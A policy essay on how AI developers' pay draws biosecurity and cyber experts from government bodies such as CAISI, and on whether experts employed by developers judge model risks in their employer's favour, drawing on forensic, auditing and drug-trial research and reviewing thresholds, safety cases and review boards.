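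Shares also make it expensive to return to government. An OpenAI specialist who left for CAISI after one year would give up about $239,000 in salary over the next three years, plus $300,000 in unvested shares. Even an employee who is eager to return to public service might sensibly wait until the fourth year, and by then the company may have granted more shares.

Federal jobs used to offer security in exchange for lower pay, but the newer posts at CAISI offer little security. NIST advertised for an offensive cyber specialist on an appointment that it may extend for up to four years. The specialist may also have to serve a one-year trial, after which the job ends automatically unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest".

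### Do people leave because of the money?

Developers' pay weakens government and nonprofits only if the pay gap is large, people move because of it, and those employers lose capacity they would otherwise have kept. The gap is large enough to matter for most of these jobs, so the argument is about the other two conditions.

The Institute for Law & AI, which interviewed practitioners in government, industry, universities and nonprofits, writes that higher pay and greater agility in the private sector keep drawing technical talent away from public service. This is informed opinion and is consistent with the salaries, but there seems to be no public count of biosecurity or cyber experts who left government for a developer, and no exit survey that asked them why. Axios based its conclusion that talent is flocking to companies on a list of vacancies, which shows only that Anthropic wanted to hire.

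Even a long list of names would not show why people moved. A government biologist who joins Anthropic gets more money, but also early access to models, faster computers and colleagues who work only on the same subject. In 2025 the biologist might also have feared losing the government job. A better test would compare the departure rates of specialists whom developers want and other scientists in the same agency. If pay is the cause, the specialists should leave faster.

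The best figures on federal departures cover all scientists. The journal *Science* compiled them from government employment records, and Genetic Literacy Project's *10,000 scientists gone* reposts them. In 2025, 10,109 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left federal jobs, 14% of those the government employed at the end of 2024. At the 14 research agencies *Science* examined closely, 11 people left for every one who joined.

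Developers can't have hired more than a tiny fraction of the people who left. If Anthropic had filled all 32 of its July 2026 misuse openings from this group, it would have hired 0.3% of them. The pattern of losses doesn't fit the pay explanation either. Departures from the 14 agencies roughly tripled in one year, and the steepest increases were at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Forest Service, whose scientists have few obvious openings at AI companies.

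Few of the departures were formal layoffs, though. The share was highest at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where 16% of the 519 people with doctorates who left were laid off. At most agencies, most of those who left retired or quit, and *Science* suggests that fear of dismissal, buyout offers and disagreement with the administration's policies influenced many of them. Higher salaries elsewhere may have swayed some, but the records don't show where anyone went next.

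These totals can hide a serious loss in a small field. If a developer hired five of CAISI's roughly 20 staff, the federal figures would barely change, but the centre would lose about a quarter of its staff. Judging the pay explanation fairly therefore requires looking at the offices that employed these experts.

### What government did to its own teams

The White House lost most of its biosecurity staff without AI developers outbidding it for them. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, a Washington Post story republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the team had as many as 30 people by the end of Joe Biden's presidency. Former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Post that cuts and reorganisations rapidly shrank the team after Donald Trump returned to office, and that at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. The people who filled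 in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND, two CIA employees with little expertise in the field, and an Air Force doctor.

The administration also removed everyone from the White House pandemic office, which it revived when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026. It closed the National Security Council's health security unit and broke up biological threat offices in two other departments. A White House official told the Post that the administration was strengthening an inadequate policy it had inherited, but did not address the questions about staff. The government got rid of scarce expertise for reasons unrelated to salaries, but these offices mostly coordinated other agencies and advised leaders, so the cuts don't directly explain any shortage of people who can test models.

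CISA, the cyber defence agency that protects civilian infrastructure, also went through cuts. The Institute for Progress reports that CISA still had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after Anthropic released the model.

CAISI's history is more relevant because its staff do the same work as an in-house misuse team. In February 2025, Fortune warned that cuts aimed at federal workers in their first year or so could be fatal to CAISI's predecessor, since most of its staff were that new. The centre survived, but its leadership has been unstable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head in April 2026, partly because the White House was hostile to Anthropic. His successor resigned within months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November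 the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration would transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Those three could be a seventh of the staff if the centre is still as small as it was. They would remain in government, and some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

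As of 30 September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams, including those for chemical and biological risk and for cyber, and none of them is hiring. This is the hardest fact to reconcile with the pay explanation, because a virologist willing to work at the centre for $197,200 can't currently do so as an ordinary federal employee.

Suppose an agency loses ten experts to developers in a year when it would have abolished eight of their posts anyway. Even if all ten left for the money, only two of them are people the agency would otherwise have kept. But that count can understate the effect of the pay gap, because managers who have to save money often do it by not replacing whoever leaves. Developers' offers then determine which expertise the agency loses, even if its budget would have forced the same number of cuts.

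The comparison with Britain also suggests that pay is not the main constraint. At $1.30 to the pound, UK AISI's top salary is slightly below CAISI's, yet Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times the staff and almost six times the funding. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable and Mythos list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. British scientists generally earn less than American ones, so the same salary is more competitive in London than in San Francisco. But UK AISI has still managed to recruit in a city that also has well-paid AI jobs, such as those at Google DeepMind.

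The pay gap is probably a bigger obstacle to rehiring government experts than it was a reason for their leaving. The administration now wants to rebuild its biological defences, but an expert who left in 2025 under threat of dismissal may since have taken a job at twice the salary, with shares that vest over several years and would be partly lost by leaving early.

### Whether the public loses when an expert joins a company

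An expert may do more good at a developer than in government. Inside the company, a biologist can test a model months before release and get a fault fixed. At CAISI, the same person might produce an excellent assessment, but Transformer notes that neither federal officials nor developers have any legal duty to heed it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the government forced them off the market in June 2026, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision. That month, the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

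The argument for joining a smaller centre instead is that one more biologist probably adds more to a staff of about 20 than to a company like Anthropic, which told Axios that it employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety. This assumes that somebody uses the centre's results. An individual choosing a job in late 2026 can easily defend joining the company, but the public would be better off if the alternatives were more attractive.

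Well-paid employees can also give money to nonprofits, and Anthropic encourages this by matching donations. The midpoint of SecureBio's salary range for its head of biosecurity response is $150,000, about a third of the midpoint for Anthropic's biological safety manager. If Anthropic matched donated shares one for one (its advertisement doesn't state the rate), an employee could cover that salary for a year by donating $75,000 of shares. But the nonprofit would still have to find somebody qualified, and the developers have shrunk the pool of candidates. A nonprofit that tests models would also come to depend on the financial success of the companies it tests.

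Some people move from companies to government. Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI, is head of AI safety at CAISI. Burns had left Anthropic for the government when the White House removed him, so the obstacle in his case was politics. UK AISI advertises that its technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. It offers recruits early access to several developers' models and freedom to do research without product pressure, neither of which a single company can easily match. These cases show that a big pay cut doesn't deter everyone, but not how many others it deterred.

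### Paying more, borrowing staff and funding CAISI

The direct remedy is to pay specialists more than the ordinary pay ceiling allows. The Institute for Progress thinks CAISI will have to do this for senior researchers and team leaders, and points to existing special pay authorities for scientific and senior posts. Those authorities also have limits, so matching Anthropic's pay would probably take a new law.

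Raising pay for a small team wouldn't cost much. Increasing the salaries of 20 experts from $197,200 to $300,000 would cost about $2.1 million a year. The Institute for Law & AI calls competitive salaries prohibitively expensive, but it is considering hundreds of specialists. Paying 300 people $300,000 each would cost $90 million a year, several times CAISI's whole budget. Government could reasonably pay well for a small permanent core and find other ways to bring in the other specialists it needs.

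Some hiring rules exclude good candidates at any salary, so changing them would widen the field without raising pay. CAISI's offensive cyber specialist must have a bachelor's degree in computer science, or one with a set amount of mathematics, statistics and computing, which rules out a skilled hacker without a degree. Anthropic accepts equivalent experience. For another post, evaluating biological AI models, NIST doesn't count education towards the qualifications and requires applicants to show experience of "customer service". CAISI also wanted its lead biologist to hold a top-secret clearance already, whereas UK AISI sponsors its virologist for clearance after making an offer.

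NIST advertised these CAISI posts under direct-hire authority, which lets managers skip the usual ranking of applicants when there is a severe shortage of candidates. This simplifies hiring but doesn't raise the pay ceiling. The Institute for Law & AI finds that even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months, and a developer may release another model in that time.

Secondments could let a specialist work for government without giving up a better-paid job. The main American scheme, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets an agency and the lending organisation share the cost. It covers universities and nonprofits but excludes for-profit companies, so SecureBio could lend CAISI a biologist but Anthropic could not. Government can appoint company staff as temporary experts or consultants, but they may not do work that regular employees already do. Schedule A appointments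 allow broader duties but no cost-sharing.

The Institute for Law & AI suggests either creating a new hiring authority for AI security specialists or opening the exchange scheme to companies, with safeguards against undue influence. The safeguards would have to be strict, since a seconded employee might otherwise help judge a model made by the company they will return to, or by its closest rival. It would be safer for seconded employees to teach government staff how to test models than to decide whether a particular model is dangerous.

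The US government has also cut staff exchanges that were working. In 2025, the National Science Foundation eliminated three-quarters of its positions for academics on temporary leave from their universities. Such academics made up 45% of the 204 people with doctorates who left the agency that year.

The Institute for Law & AI's reserve corps would avoid most of the pay gap because its members would keep their usual jobs. When the government called them up, they would get pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. If 100 reservists each served 20 days a year at CAISI's top rate, their pay would total about $1.5 million, compared with $19.7 million for 100 permanent staff. But people who work 20 days a year can't do much of the regular work of testing every major model.

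Most of these remedies need a larger CAISI budget. ABC News puts the centre's annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Institute for Progress puts it at about $15 million for the 2026 financial year by including half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. It estimates that the centre needs $26 million a year to carry out a minimal version of its duties and $84 million to carry out all of them. The president has requested $27 million for 2027. Officials prepared that request before Anthropic and OpenAI released their strongest hacking models of spring 2026.

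A draft in Congress called the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million for the federal AI security centre, while the narrower AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million because a House rule prevented the committee from going higher. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee approved a bill in June to establish the centre permanently in law. The Institute for Progress estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so an extra $5 million would pay for about 14 people.

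The Institute for Progress also supports a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that could take money from industry and philanthropists to fund fellowships and other projects at CAISI. This could raise money faster than Congress provides it, but developers would then be helping to fund the body that examines them. Public funding avoids that problem. The permanent legal basis might help recruitment as much as the extra $5 million, because an expert who gives up a company salary to join CAISI would have more reason to expect the job to survive the next reorganisation.

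## Whether employed experts judge as their employer would wish

A virologist who leaves government for a developer brings the same knowledge to the new job, but the job may gradually change how they use it. *Employer-aligned judgment* is a systematic tilt in an expert's honest assessments towards what suits the employer. An expert with this tilt believes what they write. The tilt must be systematic because everyone makes mistakes, and some will suit the employer by chance.

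Suppose a company reports that its new model gives novices little help with biology, and that Maya, the fictional biologist, did the testing. If Maya thinks the model is dangerous and wrote otherwise, she lied. If she reported a danger and an executive published something milder, her judgment was sound and the company overruled her. Something similar happened at Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) recounts that Andersen's leaders overruled recommendations on Enron from the firm's own specialists, who were supposed to hold its auditors to high standards. Maya may also have always thought people exaggerated the danger, and joined partly because the company seemed to agree. The job has changed her judgment only if she would have reached a different conclusion from the same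 evidence while working elsewhere. Readers of the company's report can't tell which of these cases they are looking at.

The worry is justified only if experts know which answer their employer would prefer. The evidence must also allow more than one honest answer, which it usually does, because nobody can test a model with real terrorists. Finally, the job must put more pressure on experts to give the preferred answer than they face against giving it.

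### How a job could tilt an honest assessment

A team can lean one way before its members start work. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 American forensic psychologists, who assess defendants for the courts, about death penalty cases. Of these, 68% would work for the defence, the prosecution or the court, 20% would refuse all such cases, and 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution. Nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defence. The 9% also opposed the death penalty most strongly. Even if each psychologist were consistent from case to case, the experts available to the two sides would differ.

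Biologists who think nobody should build frontier models probably won't apply to work at a developer, and neither will those who think the danger is imaginary. The resulting team is likely to worry about AI more than most biologists do, but to be more willing to release models than most people who share that worry.

Experts who own shares in their employer have a personal stake in what they recommend. If Maya has $2 million in equity and a delay would lower the share price by 1%, recommending the delay costs her $20,000, about a month's salary at the middle of the range OpenAI advertised for its red-teaming specialist. But a disaster that halved the share price would cost her $1 million, so a delay that reduced the chance of such a disaster by more than 2 percentage points would leave her better off on average. In theory, shares can therefore make an expert more cautious. Moore and colleagues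 doubt that people weigh the two losses so evenly, because immediate losses influence them more than distant and uncertain ones.

Loyalty to colleagues can sway an expert even when money does not. The people waiting for Maya's result may have worked on the model for a year, and she has lunch with them. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, a 2026 study, describes how working for one side can make an expert witness feel part of a team. It can also cause a kind of tunnel vision, in which the expert emphasises evidence that supports that side.

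A release deadline can change how much proof an expert asks for. Suppose Maya has a test that correctly identifies a dangerous model 80% of the time. With a week to go, she accepts a reassuring result but repeats the test after an alarming one, and reports a danger only if the second result is also alarming. She now catches a dangerous model only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). The bias comes from repeating the test only after unwelcome results, but neither she nor her colleagues would notice anything wrong, because repeating a surprising result is good scientific practice.

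Employees also depend on their company's information. If the company's threat model leaves out a route to a weapon, Maya can assess every test honestly and still miss the danger. Past decisions can also bias employees' judgment. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who tolerates a borderline practice one year and a slightly worse one the next, partly to avoid admitting that the first decision was wrong. By the fourth year the auditor is helping with a cover-up. Similarly, a tester who approved the last model might find it awkward to call a slightly more capable one dangerous.

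### Forensic experts who thought they had taken a side

The clearest experimental evidence comes from a study of forensic experts. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the files of sexually violent offenders. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the experts first attended a two-day workshop on the standard tests for assessing these offenders. They returned weeks later and met a real attorney. Each expert then scored the same four files, believing they were part of a large batch of cases. Some experts thought they were working for the prosecution and the others for the defence.

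The prosecution's experts tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores than the defence's experts did. The largest gap between the two groups' averages was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. Selection can't explain the difference, because the researchers assigned the experts to sides.

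The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the effect was much larger on the more subjective of the two tests. Not every expert showed it, so some may have judged impartially despite the average tilt.

Experts' own opinions of their impartiality do little to show which of them are biased. In Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, Murrie says that "nobody thinks they're the hired gun". *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* notes that forensic evaluators see bias in their colleagues more readily than in themselves. A developer's biologist may therefore be biased even if they sincerely deny it.

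### Auditors, and whether money or approval weighs more

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems that the official rules did not clearly settle. Half the auditors read that the company whose accounts they were checking had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time on average, compared with 21% for the others. The auditors had good reason to guard against bias, since all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen after its conviction for obstructing justice and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". When they made their own valuations instead, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so the evidence of bias is stronger for approving someone else's figures than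 for producing new ones.

A second experiment tested the effect of money on 112 people recruited mainly around two universities. In groups of four, they played the buyer and seller of a company and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers privately estimated what the company was worth, and they earned a bonus if they came close to the $14 million estimated by a panel of professors. The sellers' advisers averaged $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The advisers' estimates did not differ significantly according to whether they had a fixed fee, a share in the outcome or a chance of future business.

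The advisers knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. The buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million on average, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'.

The third experiment paid every adviser the same fee and varied how well they knew their clients. Some never met the client, some only exchanged paperwork, and some spent a few minutes discussing things like hobbies and home towns. The advisers who never met their clients were less biased, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

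These experiments don't settle whether money or approval has more influence. Taking a side changed people's private judgments even without a bonus or a friendship. But the researchers varied only a few dollars and a few minutes of conversation, so the results can't show what $2 million in shares or years of working together would do. Colleagues probably matter more from day to day, because Maya sees them every morning and one of her reports will rarely move the share price.

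How this influence affects Maya's judgement depends on what her colleagues want. Moore et al. (2006) argue that people shift towards the views of a powerful audience when they know what those views are. Wanting approval, Maya may play down an ambiguous result if her manager is impatient to launch, or overstate it if the manager praises people for discovering dangers.

### Drug trials that companies pay for

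There is much more evidence from medicine, though none of it comes from experiments on the experts themselves. The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

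The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard quality checks, and they were better at blinding, or keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their results. Medical Xpress (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, such as how it frames the question and which results it reports. A company can run a fair test of a question it chose because the answer was likely to be favourable.

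Some of the difference may arise simply because companies have good reason to spend their money on products that are likely to work. Cochrane also rated the evidence on overall conclusions as low quality. The review therefore gives readers more reason to check how a company chose its tests and worded its findings than to think that its scientists misjudge what they see.

### What carries over to a developer

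The forensic experts and the auditors were outside professionals hired by a client for a particular job, so the experiments give at least as much reason to worry about a developer's consultants as about its employees. A consultant who wants another contract has a reason to please the company, and may have less protection than an employee after delivering bad news, so replacing in-house experts with paid advisers would not remove the problem.

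The experiments may overstate how biased a misuse team would be, because its members have a less obvious side to take. The sellers' advisers knew their clients wanted a high price. Maya's company wants to release its model, but it hired her to find dangers and would suffer if she missed one.

Any bias toward the employer should be smallest in tests that a computer marks, such as a multiple-choice virology exam, and largest where an expert has to interpret the results. For example, an expert may have to judge whether a good score means that a novice could make a pathogen, and that judgement usually determines the safeguards.

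### Precautionary rulings

Two decisions in 2025 went against the companies' immediate commercial interests. In one, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, although it hadn't established that the model needed them. Its policy requires the stronger level unless the company has determined that a model is far enough below the danger threshold. The safeguards included more than 100 security controls, and classifiers that could sometimes block legitimate questions. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had already begun preparing them for future models, which made it easier to be cautious.

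A less flattering interpretation is that the provisional label was convenient for Anthropic. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of changing an earlier commitment. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its promise by treating Opus 4 as if it had reached the threshold without concluding that it had.

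OpenAI's rating of ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use a computer, is a better test because the evidence was mixed. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company rated the model High for biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Specialists from Signature Science found no significant help with designing new biological threats. Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version and saw substantial potential for uplift, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months. SecureBio found that the model correctly answered four of ten difficult questions that required searching the literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for its predecessor, o3.

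An expert who wanted to choose the lower rating could have found several reasons to do so. OpenAI instead reasoned that recent improvements might each look minor but could together take a model over the threshold. The imaginary auditor did the opposite, excusing one small step after another. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible." NTI's *Risky Business* praised the rating as an example for other developers, and OpenAI made the same precautionary decision for GPT-5.

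In 2026 the rulings became more expensive for the developers. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and blocked almost all biology on Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI delayed Astra while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI first planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers. But according to its *Safety overview* (2026), it released Astra broadly two days after confirming the Critical rating. Except in the case of Mythos Preview, these rulings changed the safeguards or the timing, and the companies could still sell the models.

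The rulings show that experts at these companies can reach unwelcome conclusions and that their employers sometimes act on them. The rulings are weaker evidence against a moderate bias toward the employer, which would matter mainly in close cases. Suppose an unbiased expert raises the alarm when the evidence of danger reaches 60 on a scale of 100, while a biased expert waits until 70. Both would raise it about a model like Astra, which belongs at roughly 90. They would disagree only about models between 60 and 70.

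ChatGPT agent was probably near the threshold for a High rating, so the ruling on it is better evidence of independence than the one on Astra. But OpenAI described its previous models as already "on the cusp" of that rating, and it had released them without it. That could have been the right decision, though bias in the employer's favor would be hardest to detect in such close cases.

### Grounds for suspicion

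Outsiders usually can't re-examine such close calls, because developers publish too little about their tests. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research group Epoch AI reviewed what eight developers had disclosed around the time of Opus 4's release. One of its examples is a trial of bioweapons planning in which Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk. People with only the internet scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would mean 125%. Anthropic didn't say whether scores could go above 100%, and if they couldn't, no plan could have reached the threshold.

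Epoch AI accepts that developers have to keep some details from attackers, but argues that disclosing the range of a scoring system would not help anyone make a weapon. It adds that developers have an incentive to test too little or to report less danger than they find, because a dangerous result creates extra work. Even so, it concludes that Anthropic's precaution was largely justified, because the published tests made it plausible that a model could help an amateur make a bioweapon, though they were not strong evidence of it.

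The amount of criticism a company attracts is a poor guide to how biased its experts are, because companies that publish more give reviewers more to criticise. Anthropic described ten biological tests for Opus 4, while OpenAI described four for its o3 and o4-mini models. Epoch AI found no sign that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had published any results.

Some judgments would be hard to check even with full disclosure. OpenAI concedes that its assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post critical of OpenAI's safeguards, argues that the company's security standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

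Developers also replace their tests when models start to pass them, often sensibly, because a test on which every model scores nearly 100% can't distinguish a new model from an old one. But a harder hacking test also produces lower scores, which can make a new model look less dangerous than it is. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI adopted a new set of hacking challenges on which models did roughly 30–50% worse. It rightly warned that the scores were not directly comparable with earlier ones and retested two older models on the new set.

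OpenAI also introduced a harder test of whether the model avoids forbidden content. The model gave acceptable answers at least 98.8% of the time in every category of the old test, but only 80.3% of the time in its worst category on the new one. The harder hacking test made the model look less capable, while the harder content test made it look less safe. Only the first result suits the company, so the new tests don't consistently favor it. It would be more worrying if a company treated a test as decisive until a model passed it, and only then decided that passing meant little. To rule that out, readers would need to know beforehand which results would change the company's mind.

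OpenAI's framework could also bias its experts' judgment. Since April 2025, it has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge publicly any adjustment to its requirements. The policy has some logic, since blocking an answer does little good if a rival's model gives it freely. But OpenAI's experts would have to judge how dangerous the rival's model is, knowing that a higher estimate could free their employer from an expensive restriction.

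### Whether experts exaggerate the danger

Critics also accuse developers of the opposite bias. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment* reports that some call Anthropic the industry's biggest doomsayer. They argue that frightening claims advertise how powerful a model is and encourage regulation that a rich company can afford but its smaller rivals can't. An expert who wanted to please such an employer would overstate the danger.

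A company's interests are more likely to lead it to overstate danger in its general warnings than in its ratings of particular models. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that a biological attack could kill millions, the company doesn't have to turn away customers. A high risk rating for a model leads to slower releases and blocked questions, and it can attract the attention of governments. In June 2026, when officials treated a bypass of Fable's safeguards as a national security threat, Anthropic argued that the danger was small.

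The most convenient finding for a developer is probably that its model is impressively powerful but has safeguards good enough for it to be sold. OpenAI's account of Astra has this form. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) contrasts the company's warning with its decision to release the model. An accurate assessment could have the same form, so the contrast isn't evidence of bias by itself. Outside tests by UK AISI supported the Critical rating, but UK AISI also found universal jailbreaks in the safeguards of OpenAI's two previous models. Readers therefore have more reason to doubt a developer's praise of its safeguards than its warnings about a model's abilities.

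Both companies have published evidence that makes their models seem less frightening. OpenAI reported the errors that would have delayed an attacker. Anthropic described AI-assisted biological attacks as unlikely but potentially very serious, and disclosed that it had found no uplift in its small laboratory trial. A team trying to alarm the public would probably have left out these details.

Anthropic's interpretation of that trial leaned towards concern, though. The company took the internet-only group's good results as a hint that a lack of practical laboratory skill might be less of a barrier than many experts think. The hypothesis is reasonable, but such a small trial can't support it strongly. The Cochrane review found a similar gap between results and conclusions in sponsored medical research, except that Anthropic's conclusion made its product sound more dangerous.

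Experts may also have their own reasons to exaggerate the threat. A biologist's work on weapons seems more important if the threat is large, and people who already worry about it are more likely to choose such work. The same is true in government and at nonprofits, so comparing employed experts with independent ones could miss a bias they share.

### What would distinguish bias from sound judgment

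An experiment like Murrie's would give much better evidence than arguments over past rulings. Researchers could collect test results and conversations from several models, remove the names, and ask a developer's employees and outside experts to rate the danger independently. Some raters would see no label, while others would learn that the material came from that developer. The averages below are invented, on a scale where 10 is the most dangerous.

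| Raters | No label | Labelled as the developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Outside experts | 6.4 | 6.3 |

In this example, the label lowers the employees' ratings by 0.8 and the outsiders' by only 0.1. The extra 0.7 is evidence of employer-aligned judgment, because the material was the same. The groups also differ by 0.4 when the material has no label, perhaps because the employees were less worried when they joined or because they understand the tests better. A label that raised the employees' ratings would instead support the charge of exaggeration.

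Employees might recognise their own model from its style, which would spoil the experiment's unlabelled condition. If the company chose the material, it might leave out a crucial test, and both groups could then agree on the wrong rating. Researchers would need to add material that the company hadn't selected.

Another test would be for employees and outsiders to record, before a laboratory trial, how much they expect the model to help, and then compare their predictions with the result. Errors that mostly favoured the employer would suggest bias, whereas ordinary uncertainty would tend to produce errors in both directions. If an unbiased expert makes ten errors, there is about a 17% chance that at least seven will favour the employer. With 40 errors, the chance that at least 28 will do so falls to about 1%, but few laboratory trials take place each year, so collecting that many results could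 take a long time.

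## Arrangements meant to protect independent judgment

Experiments to establish whether experts are biased could take years, but a developer has to decide about its next model within weeks. In the meantime, it can organise the work so that a biased expert does less damage. Most of the available arrangements guard against only one kind of pressure.

### Setting the threshold before the test

Setting a threshold in advance stops people from changing it once they know the result. Maya's chance of catching a dangerous model fell from 80% to 64% because she repeated the test only when the first result was alarming. Suppose she had instead promised in writing to run the test twice regardless, and to report a danger if either run was alarming. If the runs are independent, she would catch a dangerous model 96% of the time (1 − 0.2²). But if one run wrongly flags a safe model 10% of the time, her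 false alarm rate would rise to 19%.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, partly follows this approach. Staff run automated tests and compare the results with scores, fixed beforehand, that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. They then consider other evidence, such as expert red-teaming, and reach a "holistic judgment". Staff need some discretion because tests can be faulty, but it lets bias back in for close cases, where bias matters most. A company could reduce the problem by letting judgment raise a rating but never lower it. OpenAI's precautionary ratings already lean this way.

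A fixed threshold doesn't help if it was badly chosen, as with the planning trial whose danger level may have been impossible to reach. The company can also change the threshold. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to this framework, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them, so it could release a model under a new rule before publishing that rule.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It addresses tunnel vision and unexamined assumptions by requiring the author to write down every step of the reasoning. If the conclusion depends on novices failing at a certain laboratory procedure, a virologist who disagrees can challenge that claim.

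In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also calls for safety-case reviews before releasing a model that has reached one of the framework's thresholds, and before some large internal deployments.

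People who write a safety case usually know which conclusion the company hopes for. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. A tester who approved the last three models could easily assume that the fourth is safe too. The remedy is to have someone else look for flaws in the argument and to give them the evidence they need to find them.

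### Who can overrule the experts

If the team reports outside the product organisation, the person who decides a team member's promotion isn't also waiting to launch the model. Companies have handled this differently. In its July 2026 reorganisation, OpenAI put safety under an executive who also runs research. Google moved its risk assessors further from the product, but into a division with its own interest in the company's reputation. Complete separation would make such staff the same as outside testers, except that they would hold company shares.

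A review body spreads the decision among several people. Its members may have less invested in the model than the team that built it, and a tester who accepted a borderline result last year no longer judges the next one alone. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The group also depends on what the testers tell it, and its members are leaders at OpenAI.

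The board committee that oversees these decisions belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that is supposed to keep the company to its mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical assessment of OpenAI's restructuring, warns that the nonprofit may lack the staff and access it needs for proper oversight, but acknowledges that much of the relevant information is not public.

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. A February 2026 rewrite of the policy added regular risk reports, some of which outside reviewers examine. Google DeepMind's framework leaves the decision to internal governance bodies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier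 AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the features developers' policies share, but intending to have oversight doesn't determine who has the final say in a disagreement.

None of the three companies seems to have promised to tell the public when its decision-makers reject their experts' advice. OpenAI's governance framework requires a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold, but it doesn't require OpenAI to publish a rejected recommendation. Someone reading a system card therefore can't tell whether the company's experts agreed with the rating or were overruled. A company could at least publish how often it overruled its experts each year without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

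### Recording disagreement

A right to record dissent would help when Maya reports a danger and an executive publishes something milder. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a technical decision can file a written opinion. A panel examines it, and the employee can ask the agency to release the file.

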